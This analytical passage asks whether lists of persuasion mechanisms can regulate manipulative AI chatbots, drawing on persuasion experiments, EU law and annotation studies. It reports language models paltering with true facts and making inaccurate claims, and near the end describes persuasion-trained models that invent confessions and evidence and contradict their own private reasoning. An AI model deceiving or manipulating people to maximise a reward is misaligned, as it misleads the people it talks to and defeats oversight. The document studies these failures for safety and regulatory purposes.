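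The retailer might not even need them. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary for the two squares against a simulation based on 484 people's ordinary choices. The simulation somewhat overestimated how often people would choose the target, predicting 76% of the time when the actual figure was 70%, but it was accurate enough for the adversary to learn a method that worked. Conversation offers far more possible moves than two squares, so a similar search for sales talk would be much harder and the simulation less reliable.

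An auditor could run the same kind of search to find dangerous sequences before the retailer does. An easier test would be to show new people the messages from a chatbot's most successful conversations in a different order. If they buy just as often, screening single messages is probably enough. If sales fall sharply, the order may explain much of the chatbot's success. A small drop would prove little, because a shuffled conversation also makes less sense.

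## Can a complete list separate manipulation from honest persuasion?

A list of every mechanism through which one person can influence another would include giving reasons, earning trust and citing experts, so the auditor couldn't forbid everything on it without forbidding ordinary conversation. If she kept only the harmful entries, she could use the list as a set of prohibitions, but it would no longer be complete. Even if all influence works through a few known mechanisms, some manipulation may work through the ones she removed.

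### A doctor and a fraudster

A dermatologist examines a patient's mole and says, "I'm a skin specialist, and I'd have that removed this week." On a website, a man with no medical training wears a white coat, calls himself a skin specialist and recommends a cream he sells. Both appeal to authority, and the patient and the customer may reason in the same way: skin specialists know about skin, this person is a skin specialist, so I should do what they recommend.

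A doctor and a fraudster posing as one can both persuade by appealing to authority, so a list that forbids such appeals rules out the doctor's honest advice, and a list that omits them permits the fraud. Splitting the entry into genuine and fake authority, and forbidding only the fake kind, would not distinguish two mechanisms. Whether the speaker went to medical school is a fact about the speaker, so no finer division of the listener's psychology would separate the two cases.

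A ban on fake authority is still a good rule, but the fraudster can get around it by hiring a real dermatologist and secretly paying her a commission on every jar. She may even believe in the cream. The substitution argument applies here too, because the auditor would then need an entry for hidden payments, and perhaps another for specialists who give advice outside their field.

Listeners often can't tell manipulation from honest persuasion. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. Depending on the group, the assistant had a record of arguing for the right answer always, half the time or never. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one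 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, though Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Most of the fraudster's customers get no such feedback, because it may take months to discover that a cream has done nothing for a mole.

One could also grade mechanisms by how harmful they usually are, as El-Sayed and colleagues did, or sort them into acceptable and unacceptable, as Wei and colleagues did with 42 strategies. This works for threats, which are rarely honest persuasion. It doesn't help with authority, because the doctor and the fraudster would get the same grade.

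### The strongest lever is one that nobody would ban

The largest experiments on persuasion by AI suggest that the most powerful mechanisms are not things like threats and fake deadlines. If they were, the dilemma would matter little in practice, because even an incomplete list of bad mechanisms would take away most of a persuader's power.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, in which 19 language models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight instructions. Seven described a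 strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or presenting facts and evidence, and the eighth only told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

The instruction to present facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims per conversation (information density) explained 44% of the variation in effect between all conditions, and 75% among models that commercial developers had refined. These percentages describe why some conditions persuaded more than others, not how much of the total persuasion came from facts.

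Personalisation, by contrast, added only 0.43 points on average, even when models were given a person's age, politics and reasons for holding an opinion. This supports the finite-mechanisms reply, because a persuader who knows the customer well was one of the most likely sources of strong unlisted influence. But the models had only single conversations with strangers, so the result is weak evidence about a chatbot that has talked with someone for a year.

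The researchers used a language model to check 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them as accurate, but accuracy tended to be lower where persuasion was greater. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 500 conversations that their analysis predicted would be most persuasive, models made 22 claims per conversation, and almost 30% were inaccurate.

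Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence against the idea that the false claims were what persuaded people. Telling one model to use fabricated information made it less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of producing so many claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) points to the same factor. The study analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders competed for bonuses of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had weeks to prepare. The table gives each group's effect on political opinions, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

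| Persuader | Change in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | 13.9 |

The limits on speed and length removed the AI's entire advantage over the coached debaters. They also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. So the AI seems to have won by making many more checkable claims than the debaters, who used the same method.

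When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Facts matter less when the aim is to get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested eight strategies for getting people to sign real petitions. Facts about the issue were the least effective, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points, while a combination of all the strategies was the most effective, at 23.7 points. A rule that allowed only facts about the issue would still have preserved 68% (16.2 ÷ 23.7) of the largest effect. The best single strategy, at 21.2 points, was getting people to plan when and how they would act ("implementation intentions"), which few regulators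 would want to ban either.

These results support one part of the finite-mechanisms reply. A persuader beat world champions by giving people facts, a mechanism everyone already knew about, and nothing in the experiments required an exotic one. But the results also make it harder to turn the list into a set of prohibitions, because nobody would prohibit giving people facts.

They also show a gap in R, which counts only the manipulative influence left outside the list. A persuader that relies on the 37 claims in a conversation hasn't evaded any rule if those claims are true and fairly chosen, but it has if a third of them are false, and R may then be close to 1. The mechanism could be the same in both cases, so nobody can calculate R from a list of mechanisms alone.

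### Adding a second condition

A defender of the reply can sensibly answer that the list was always meant to forbid each mechanism only when a further condition holds, such as false content, concealment or impaired deliberation.

These conditions follow from the usual definitions of manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe rational persuasion as open about its goals and successful only if its evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. The table shows one way to apply the three conditions to four mechanisms.

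| Mechanism | False content | Concealment | Impaired deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A salesman claims a medical degree he doesn't have | A real doctor hides her commission | A clinic demands a decision minutes after a frightening diagnosis |
| Social proof | A shop invents "nine out of ten parents" | The nine out of ten got the warranty free | A chatbot repeats the figure until a tired customer gives in |
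| Scarcity | "Only two left" when there are fifty | The shop doesn't mention tomorrow's delivery | A customer has thirty seconds to choose between two long contracts |
| Giving facts | A seller makes up a battery test | A seller leaves out the tests the laptop failed | A chatbot sends forty claims faster than anyone can check them |

With these conditions, the list can include every mechanism without forbidding honest persuasion. The dermatologist in the mole example meets none of them, the man in the white coat meets the first, and his hired specialist meets the second.

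False content is the easiest condition to apply, and *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of how much applying it achieves. The researchers asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had GPT-4o argue for or against it. Fact-checking rated 91% of the theories as false. When the model argued for a theory and was allowed to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When it was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points. The instruction did not significantly weaken the model's arguments against conspiracy theories, so it reduced misleading influence and left honest influence nearly intact.

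However, part of the improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the conspiracy theory as instructed, and often argued against it. When it did follow the instruction, it kept 64% of its original effect. It did this mostly by "paltering", which means using true statements to mislead, for example by stressing suspicious details and leaving out the context that explains them.

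If the rule is "no false claims", that 64% is a rough estimate of R for conspiracy theories. It could be too high, because about 6% of the model's claims were still plainly false and the model may have complied most readily where it had more suggestive true facts to use. It could also be too low, because nobody had trained the model to mislead people with true statements.

The result seems to conflict with the political experiments, where telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. A likely explanation is that most political positions have plenty of true facts to support them, so lying adds little, while a false conspiracy theory has fewer.

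A condition about concealment should catch paltering, but it is much harder to apply. Every speaker leaves things out, and even the dermatologist doesn't list every study on moles, so the auditor again needs to know what a fair account would have included.

It is even harder to tell when a persuader has impaired someone's deliberation. The unrestricted AI in the contest with debaters wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this speed may have given people less opportunity to question what they read. They also give three possible reasons why people are persuaded more when they read more claims. Each claim may add a little, a larger number may be more likely to include one that suits the listener, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The last would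 be Petty and Briñol's simple cue, and it is the least rational of the three.

The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right. If people had merely counted arguments, the AI's effect would probably have faded faster than the debaters', but at least as large a share of it remained. This is some evidence that people thought about what they read. It doesn't show that they thought well, since they could hardly tell which claims were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (r = 0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

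### How two EU laws do it

Legislators faced the same dilemma, and neither of the two main EU laws on manipulation relies on mechanisms alone.

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, names three kinds of technique: subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" and deceptive. Its history shows how hard it is to limit the list to one kind. The European Commission's original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques, and the others came in after amendments from the European Parliament, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. "Purposefully manipulative" is also close to a catch-all.

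The article therefore leaves most of the sorting to further conditions. As the German regulator explains in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, the conditions are cumulative, so a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

1. Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system that deploys one of these techniques.
2. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
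3. It does so by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision, in the wording that *Article 5*, an online copy of the text, reproduces.
4. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The words "or the effect" matter for the laptop retailer, whose software found its methods without anyone intending to manipulate customers. The Future of Privacy Forum confirms that the ban applies even without such an intention. But the harm condition would probably exempt the retailer. A customer who buys an unnecessary warranty loses perhaps €100, which doesn't seem like significant harm, even if a million other customers do the same. Akbulut and colleagues set a lower threshold in their tests, partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

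The Commission published guidelines on these prohibitions in February 2025. They are not binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes. The guidelines exempt "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as transparent and respectful of individual autonomy. This standard applies to how a mechanism is used, so the dermatologist would pass and the fraudster would fail, although both rely on authority.

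The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which covers selling to consumers in general, combines a closed blacklist with a general clause. The blacklist contains 35 practices by EU Monitor's count. These are unfair in all circumstances, so an inspector doesn't have to show that a particular shopper was misled. The directive calls the blacklist the "full list" and gives legal certainty as its purpose (*Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2005). Unlike the list in the proposed Digital Fairness Act, the blacklist can be changed only by revising the directive.

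Several entries on the blacklist concern authority, and each has a second condition. A trader may not display a quality mark "without having obtained the necessary authorisation", or claim to have signed a code of conduct if he hasn't. The drafters evidently saw that they couldn't ban appeals to authority, so they banned particular lies that use them.

The rest of the directive covers practices that the blacklist leaves out. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices. The factors that can make a practice aggressive include threatening language and exploiting a misfortune, such as a death in the family, serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The general clause also prohibits any practice that falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour.

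The fraudster's fake degree would count as misleading. His hired dermatologist's hidden commission might count as a misleading omission, and if it didn't, a court could still turn to the general clause. These open-ended provisions allow the directive to deal with a tactic that nobody had thought of in 2005, while the closed list makes decisions faster and more certain.

### What is left for the list to do

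If the conditions separate the doctor from the fraudster, the list of mechanisms isn't needed to decide what is forbidden. A regulator could discard the list and write only, "Do not influence people through false content, concealment or impaired deliberation." This rule would give the same verdict in all twelve cells of the table above, and it would also cover mechanisms that nobody has discovered.

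Enforcing rules against false content doesn't require the list. In 2025, Hackenburg's team checked nearly half a million claims without deciding which mechanism each one used. In a test sample, their software's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The list is more useful for the other two conditions, because it helps the auditor decide what to check. If a message appeals to authority, she should find out who pays the speaker. If it appeals to social proof, she should ask how the seller chose the customers he counted. An auditor told only to look for "concealment" in ten thousand transcripts wouldn't know where to begin.

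The defender might then claim that the conditions are exhaustive, even if the mechanisms aren't. This is plausible only because one condition, impaired deliberation, is so broad that it works as a catch-all, much like "other manipulative techniques". For example, the companion chatbot kept users from leaving by saying "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The sentence is true if the chatbot does have something to add, and it hides nothing except perhaps the company's motive. Yet people found it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. If it is manipulation, it must be because it impairs deliberation, and reasonable people could disagree about whether making someone curious for a minute and a half does that.

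A regulator could make the conditions more precise, for example by requiring sellers to disclose commissions or to wait a day before closing a large sale. These are good rules, but they form another list, and a persuader can look for what it omits.

The second condition changes what happens when the list has a gap. A plain blacklist leaves an unlisted method legal until someone adds it. A general clause with a list of mechanisms as a guide already forbids the method if it meets the condition, but the auditor is less likely to notice it.

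## Can listed mechanisms be recognised in a conversation, and do they explain its effect?

An auditor can use a list of mechanisms only if she can tell which entry a message belongs to. Mechanisms operate in the customer's head, so she has to infer them from the transcript alone. If she often infers wrongly, even a complete list won't help her much.

### One expert, several mechanisms

Suppose the retailer's chatbot recommends the three-year warranty and says the advice comes from an electrical engineer. The auditor can mark this as an appeal to authority. She still knows little about how mentioning the engineer affects the customer, because the experiments that Petty and Briñol summarise show that the same kind of expert can influence people in several ways.

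If the customer has little reason to think about the warranty, the engineer probably acts as a simple cue. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman found in 1981 that when a message had little personal relevance, experts persuaded people more than non-experts did, however good or bad the arguments were.

If the customer is thinking a moderate amount, the engineer may change how carefully he reads. Priester and Petty found in 1995 that people examined a message more closely when they doubted the source's trustworthiness. A trusted engineer could therefore make the customer read less carefully, which helps the retailer if the arguments for the warranty are weak.

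If he is thinking hard, naming the engineer before the message can bias his thoughts, while doing so afterwards can change his confidence in them. In Chaiken and Maheswaran's experiment, the bias appeared only when the topic was important, and on an unimportant topic expertise worked as a cue. Briñol, Petty and Tormala (2004) gave people strong arguments for phosphate detergents and only then attributed them to either a government consumer agency or a major phosphate manufacturer. Both groups had equally favourable thoughts, but those who heard about the agency trusted their thoughts more and liked the detergents better.

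A credible source can make weak arguments less persuasive, as happened with arguments for the pain reliever Confrin. An auditor who marks "authority" and expects more sales could therefore be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as the process behind it.

Psychologists can tell these processes apart because they control the message. They give some people strong arguments and others weak ones. If the strength of the arguments affects attitudes, people must have been thinking about them. The auditor has only one version of each conversation, so she can't run this test.

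A defender of the finite-mechanisms reply could settle for a list at Cialdini's level of detail, where "authority" is often visible in the text. This defence would require that people or software can recognise the list's entries reliably.

### How often do coders agree?

Researchers have tested recognition most thoroughly on propaganda techniques, which are more specific than Cialdini's principles and so perhaps easier to spot. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) reports how well annotators agreed when they labelled 18 techniques in a standard collection of English news articles. Agreement is given as a gamma score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When annotators worked separately, their agreement on which phrases contained which technique was only 0.24 to 0.28. It rose to between 0.39 and 0.74 after they consolidated their labels with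 a third annotator.

Most of the initial disagreement was about where the propaganda was, not what kind it was. Agreement on which phrases were propaganda, ignoring the technique, was barely higher, at 0.30 to 0.34. This may be the more serious problem for an auditor, because she can look up a technique in her list only after she notices a suspicious phrase.

Piskorski and colleagues report that red herrings, strawmen and deliberate vagueness were among the techniques that gave their annotators the most trouble in parliamentary debates and social media posts. To spot a red herring, the reader has to remember the original issue, and in a complex debate a change of topic can seem relevant. To recognise a strawman, the reader has to remember what the opponent really said. Deliberate vagueness is hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing. Unlike a loaded word, all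 three depend on evidence that lies partly outside the sentence.

### What can software recognise?

Researchers usually score such software by its F1, which combines precision (the share of its labels that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it finds).

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

For example, suppose a body of sales chats contains 100 appeals to fear. The software marks 50 messages as appeals to fear, and 40 of those labels are correct. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 40%, and its F1 is about 53 out of 100. A macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all techniques, so rare techniques count as much as common ones. A micro-F1 is calculated from all the cases pooled together, so common techniques affect it most.

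*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for journalists and fact-checkers that includes a classifier for 23 persuasion techniques. Across nine languages, the classifier's macro-F1 averaged 23.7 and its micro-F1 41.8. The gap suggests it does much worse on rare techniques than on common ones. The classifier comes from research published in 2023 and 2024, so newer software may well do better.

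Jose and colleagues did much better, with an average F1 of 82, but on an easier task. They looked for only six of the 18 techniques, chosen mostly because they were common, and trained a separate classifier for each. They also asked only whether a sentence contained the technique, not which words did, and that change alone raised the F1 from 30 to 82. Even then, they dropped one of the six techniques (casting doubt on someone's credibility) from their analysis because the software agreed so poorly with human experts about it. They estimate that the five remaining classifiers can reliably catch 68% of the propaganda instances in the original collection. An auditor who wants reliable labels may therefore have to shorten her list, which would reduce its use coverage.

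Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a language model to find eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, in conversations about public policy. The model was right on 94.8% of a set of clear examples labelled by outside experts. But it matched the labels of ordinary human raters only 57.3% of the time on responses that an earlier version had flagged, which included many borderline cases and no obvious negatives.

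Experts who reviewed a small sample of these difficult cases agreed even less with the ordinary raters than with the software. On Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 0 means chance, the experts scored 0.15 with the software and −0.046 with the ordinary raters. This suggests that the software is not solely to blame. Perhaps some of these cases have no correct label. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the cues are partly open to interpretation and lack precise linguistic markers.

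The high score on clear examples is therefore evidence that an auditor can recognise a mechanism in a line like "Only two left!", but much weaker evidence that she can recognise one in a question about somebody's daughter.

### What is in the messages without a label?

The list may miss some influence. In most dialogue studies, coders leave a large residual class, which researchers can check for anything persuasive.

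In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tutorial on how language models work would make people harder to persuade. Afterwards, 274 people each talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a charity donation, one tried to get money out of them by any means, and one recommended hotels. The researchers had GPT-4o use an existing list of persuasion strategies to label every sentence the chatbots wrote.

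| Chatbot | Sentences | Share without a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 5,078 | 52.1% |
| Money by any means | 3,610 | 47.9% |
| Hotel recommendation | 1,878 | 31.3% |

Fan and colleagues describe the unlabelled sentences as greetings, chit-chat and the like, but don't break them down. One of the researchers checked 210 labels by hand and found 88% correct. GPT-4o both wrote the chatbots' messages and judged whether they were persuasive.

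The sentence labels are a problem too. The second chatbot's task was to extract money without naming a particular cause, yet only 40 of its 3,610 sentences (1.1%) were labelled as unethical strategies. The "ethical" total includes 230 appeals to scarcity. Of the 76 people who talked to this chatbot, 22 agreed to pay, although they knew that nobody would really take their money. One explained that, according to the chatbot, "I can be refunded if it doesn't work out". A coder can't tell from that promise alone whether the refund exists.

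*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) describes its residual class in much more detail. The study used 1,017 text conversations in which one online worker tried to persuade another to give part of their earnings to Save the Children. Three language models labelled the persuaders' 10,600 turns from a list of 41 strategies, which draws on Cialdini's principles and Marwell and Schmitt's list. The main model labelled 44% of the turns "conversation management" rather than any of the 41 strategies.

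| Type of conversation management | Turns | Share of all turns |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting or rapport | 1,060 | 10.0% |
| Acknowledgement | 1,022 | 9.6% |
| Asking whether the person knows the charity | 792 | 7.5% |
| Other non-persuasive turns | 608 | 5.7% |
| Logistics | 350 | 3.3% |
| Asking about donation habits | 325 | 3.1% |
| Closing the conversation | 297 | 2.8% |
| Qualifying questions | 138 | 1.3% |
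| Asking for permission or time | 69 | 0.7% |

Some of these turns could easily be persuasive. A person who has just said that she usually gives to charity may find it awkward to refuse a donation, an example of Cialdini's principle of consistency. Rapport is one of the six mechanisms in the Google DeepMind map, and a model using this list would probably label the chatbot's question about the daughter as "greeting or rapport".

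The four kinds of question in the table make up 1,324 turns. If those are the only attempts at influence in the residual class, the list's use coverage is 82%. It is 100% if no turn in the class is an attempt and 56% if every turn is. The result therefore depends mainly on which turns the researchers count as persuasion.

A low figure here would not prove that the list lacks a mechanism. The question about donation habits fits under "commitment and consistency", which is already on the list, but the model didn't put it there. The 608 "other" turns are a better place to look for unnamed methods, and one person could read them all in a day or two.

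### Do manipulative cues predict who is persuaded?

Good labels would still be of limited use if the techniques they identify had little to do with whether people change their minds. Akbulut and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In each country, people considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They stated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then did one of three things:

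- They talked to a model that had instructions to push them covertly in one direction and to use specific manipulative cues ("explicit steering").
- They talked to a model with a covert goal but no instruction to use the cues. Its instructions also told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation ("non-explicit steering").
- They read a set of one-sided flip cards, without any AI.

Afterwards they stated their view again and decided whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told everyone this at the end.

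The eight cues came from El-Sayed and colleagues' map: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their environment, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The researchers counted them only in the policy conversations, because they had validated their software only on those. The next table shows the results, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

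| | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model responses with at least one cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Strengthened an existing view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

("Strengthened" means that someone moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale.)

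Explicit steering more than tripled the share of responses with a cue, but none of the outcomes differed significantly between the two AI groups. Both groups changed their views and agreed to sign more often than people who read the cards. Because the researchers assigned people at random, a prior difference between the groups is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit from the cues.

One cue per conversation may be enough, with further cues adding nothing. But if a single cue had a large effect, the two groups should still have differed noticeably. Conversations had at least five exchanges, and if cues were scattered at random, about 37% of five-response conversations under non-explicit steering would contain at least one, compared with about 84% under explicit steering.

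The individual cues had mixed associations with the outcomes. People were less likely to move in the model's direction if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had made them doubt their environment or maligned other groups. These correlations are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests, and a model may well appeal to fear because somebody is already resisting.

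The instruction to manipulate did have an effect in other domains. In the health studies, 55% of people switched to the other supplement under explicit steering, compared with 41% under non-explicit steering and 46% with the cards. In finance, explicit steering led more people to strengthen their original choice, 49% compared with 42%. Nobody counted the cues in those conversations, so it isn't clear which of them, if any, were responsible. Results also differed between countries, significantly so in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two. A cue that has no effect in one country could therefore work in another.

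The eight cues cover only manipulative methods of persuasion. The second model may have persuaded people mainly with facts and arguments, and if so, its success doesn't count against the list as a guide to manipulation. But the policy results do show that an auditor who counted cues would have ranked the first model as far more dangerous, although it persuaded hardly any extra people.

### Forty-one strategies and a donation

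Petrova and colleagues used a longer list, which also included honest methods such as rational appeals, so it had a better chance of explaining the outcome. Of the people in their conversations, 53.6% donated. The researchers tested how well the kinds of strategy in a conversation predicted a donation.

The strategies hardly predicted who donated. The pseudo R² used to measure prediction (unrelated to the coverage ratio R) is 0 if the strategies predict no better than the overall donation rate and 1 if they predict every decision perfectly. The broad categories of strategy scored about 0.015. If you picked one donor and one non-donor at random, a model using only the categories would rate the donor as likelier to give 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

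Two individual strategies stood out. People donated in 32.7% of conversations with an appeal to guilt, compared with 56.0% of those without one. They donated in 72.2% of conversations that used reciprocity, such as an offer to match the donation, compared with 52.2% of those that didn't.

Neither figure shows that the strategy caused the difference. Petrova and colleagues' example of reciprocity begins "That's great! Every bit helps", which sounds like a reply to someone who has already agreed to give. Persuaders may have resorted to guilt after other methods had failed, which could explain why 45.9% donated when it first appeared early in a conversation but only 15.6% did when it first appeared late.

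Prediction improved to about 0.08 when the researchers added how positive and interested the other person sounded in their replies. But those replies came during the conversation, so they may be early signs of the decision rather than causes of it.

### Noisy labels, weak techniques or missing mechanisms?

A defender of the finite-mechanisms reply can explain these results without admitting that the lists omit anything. If the labels are often wrong, they will predict badly even if the techniques work. As a rough guide, when one noisy label predicts an outcome:

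**Share of variation explained ≈ true share × reliability of the label**

The three models that labelled the donation conversations agreed only moderately on the individual strategies (Cohen's kappa of 0.38 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). If kappa is treated as the reliability of the labels, correcting for noise would raise the pseudo R² from 0.015 to between 0.03 and 0.04. This calculation is rough because neither kappa nor the pseudo R² is quite the quantity the correction formula calls for, but a very strong relationship would probably still be visible despite this much noise.

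The results for guilt are similar. The main model found guilt in 104 conversations and the other two models in 35 and 36, and all three agreed on only 16. Despite this disagreement, the donation rate was 23 to 24 percentage points lower in the conversations labelled as containing guilt, whichever model did the labelling.

The labels were crude in other ways, though. Each turn could receive only one label, and the analysis recorded whether a category appeared in a conversation, not how often or how skilfully the persuader used it. Appeals to norms, morality or values appeared in 72% of conversations, so their presence did little to distinguish one conversation from another.

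The defender can also say that some listed techniques are weak, which fits the policy experiment, where adding cues achieved little. This would help the reply in one respect, because a ban on a weak technique gives a persuader no reason to look for a substitute. But it would also mean that whoever compiled the list was wrong about which mechanisms are strong, and the reply requires the known mechanisms to include the strong ones.

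Most of the 98.5% of variation that a score of 0.015 leaves unexplained may have nothing to do with the persuader, since some people are generous and others need the money. The score therefore doesn't show that unknown mechanisms are responsible for the rest. Strategies that explained 3 or 4% of the variation in who donates would account for most of the persuader's influence if everything the persuader wrote could explain only 5%, but for about a tenth of it if the persuader's words could explain 30%.

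So researchers need to know how much the persuaders' words can explain. They could train software to predict donations from the persuaders' full text, test it on new conversations, and compare its predictions with those based on the strategy labels. Combined with more careful labelling, this would help considerably to distinguish the three explanations.

| Test | If the labels are noisy | If the techniques are weak | If the list omits something strong |
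|---|---|---|---|
| Careful coders relabel the conversations | The labels predict better | Little change | Little change |
| Software predicts from the full text | It beats the original labels | It does little better | It beats even the careful labels |

In the second test, the software would learn to pick up persuaders' reactions to good news, such as "That's great!" Researchers could avoid this by using only opening messages or by assigning scripts to persuaders at random.

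If the full text still predicted persuasion much better than careful labels did, the labels might be missing something honest. Information density, for example, predicted persuasion well in the political experiments. To test this, researchers could remove every listed technique from the most successful messages and show the edited versions to new people. If the messages still worked, open coding of the remaining content would show whether it was good evidence or a method that belongs on the list.

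## What happens when a system is trained to persuade while a list is enforced?

Suppose someone starts to enforce a list while a persuader is still learning. If the substitution argument is right, the persuader's results should fall at first and then recover as it finds unlisted methods, whereas they should stay down if the finite-mechanisms reply is right. In October 2026, Wei and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Princeton University published an experiment that comes close to testing this.

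### A prosecutor rewarded for changing a judge's mind

They built a game from 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One language model, the sender, plays the prosecutor, and another, the receiver, plays the judge. The sender has three turns to argue for a conviction, using a fixed set of evidence that the receiver can't see. After each turn, the receiver gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. Invented facts are fairly easy to detect because every fact the sender presents should match an item in the set.

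The senders were small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The receiver was the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Most of the results concern a "stubborn" receiver, whose instructions set its initial probability of guilt at 10%. Wei and colleagues trained the senders on 1,121 trials and tested them on the other 100. At first the reward was simply:

**Reward = final probability of guilt − initial probability of guilt**

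Answers in the right format also received a small bonus. Each training step shifted the sender towards its best-scoring attempt at a case.

The senders became much more persuasive. After 100 training steps, both raised the probability of guilt by an average of 0.86, out of a possible 0.9, up from 0.49 for the smaller sender and 0.37 for the larger one. They also became less honest. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%, and invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, for example, the prosecutor invented a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a public house, even though all the trials took place in 1913 or earlier, before surveillance video existed.

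The same senders also invented more when they played an estate agent or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained for. El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern in *Moloch's Bargain* when they trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were told to stay truthful.

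Instructions had no lasting effect in the courtroom either. When Wei and colleagues gave the senders definitions of every permitted and forbidden strategy, the number of misaligned strategies fell by 6% and 14% before training, but rose again soon after training began. One sender wrote in its private reasoning that it would make no false claims, then gave a letter a date and a history of verification that were not in the evidence.

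Some of this may be confusion rather than deceit. As training went on, senders more often accepted invented claims as true when the researchers asked about them. But teaching the senders to spot inventions, which they learned to do almost perfectly, barely changed how many misaligned strategies they used. This supports the first premise of the substitution argument, that the persuader selects its methods by their results. To have much effect, a list therefore has to change the reward, not just what the persuader knows.

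### A fine for each listed strategy

Four of the 11 misaligned strategies on Wei and colleagues' list distort the facts: false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours. The other seven are coercive, such as threats, impersonating an authority, misstating the burden of proof and dictating what the judge should believe. In the second part of the experiment, the researchers gave the senders the full list of 42 strategies and subtracted a penalty for each misaligned strategy that appeared in a game:

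**Reward = final probability − initial probability − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies used**

The penalty discourages lying but doesn't rule it out. Suppose honest arguments raise the probability of guilt from 10% to 60%, for a reward of 0.5, and an invented confession would raise it to 95%. The reward for the invention is 0.85 without the penalty and 0.55 with it, still slightly more than the reward for honesty. If the sender also tells the judge what to believe, a second penalty cuts the reward to 0.25.

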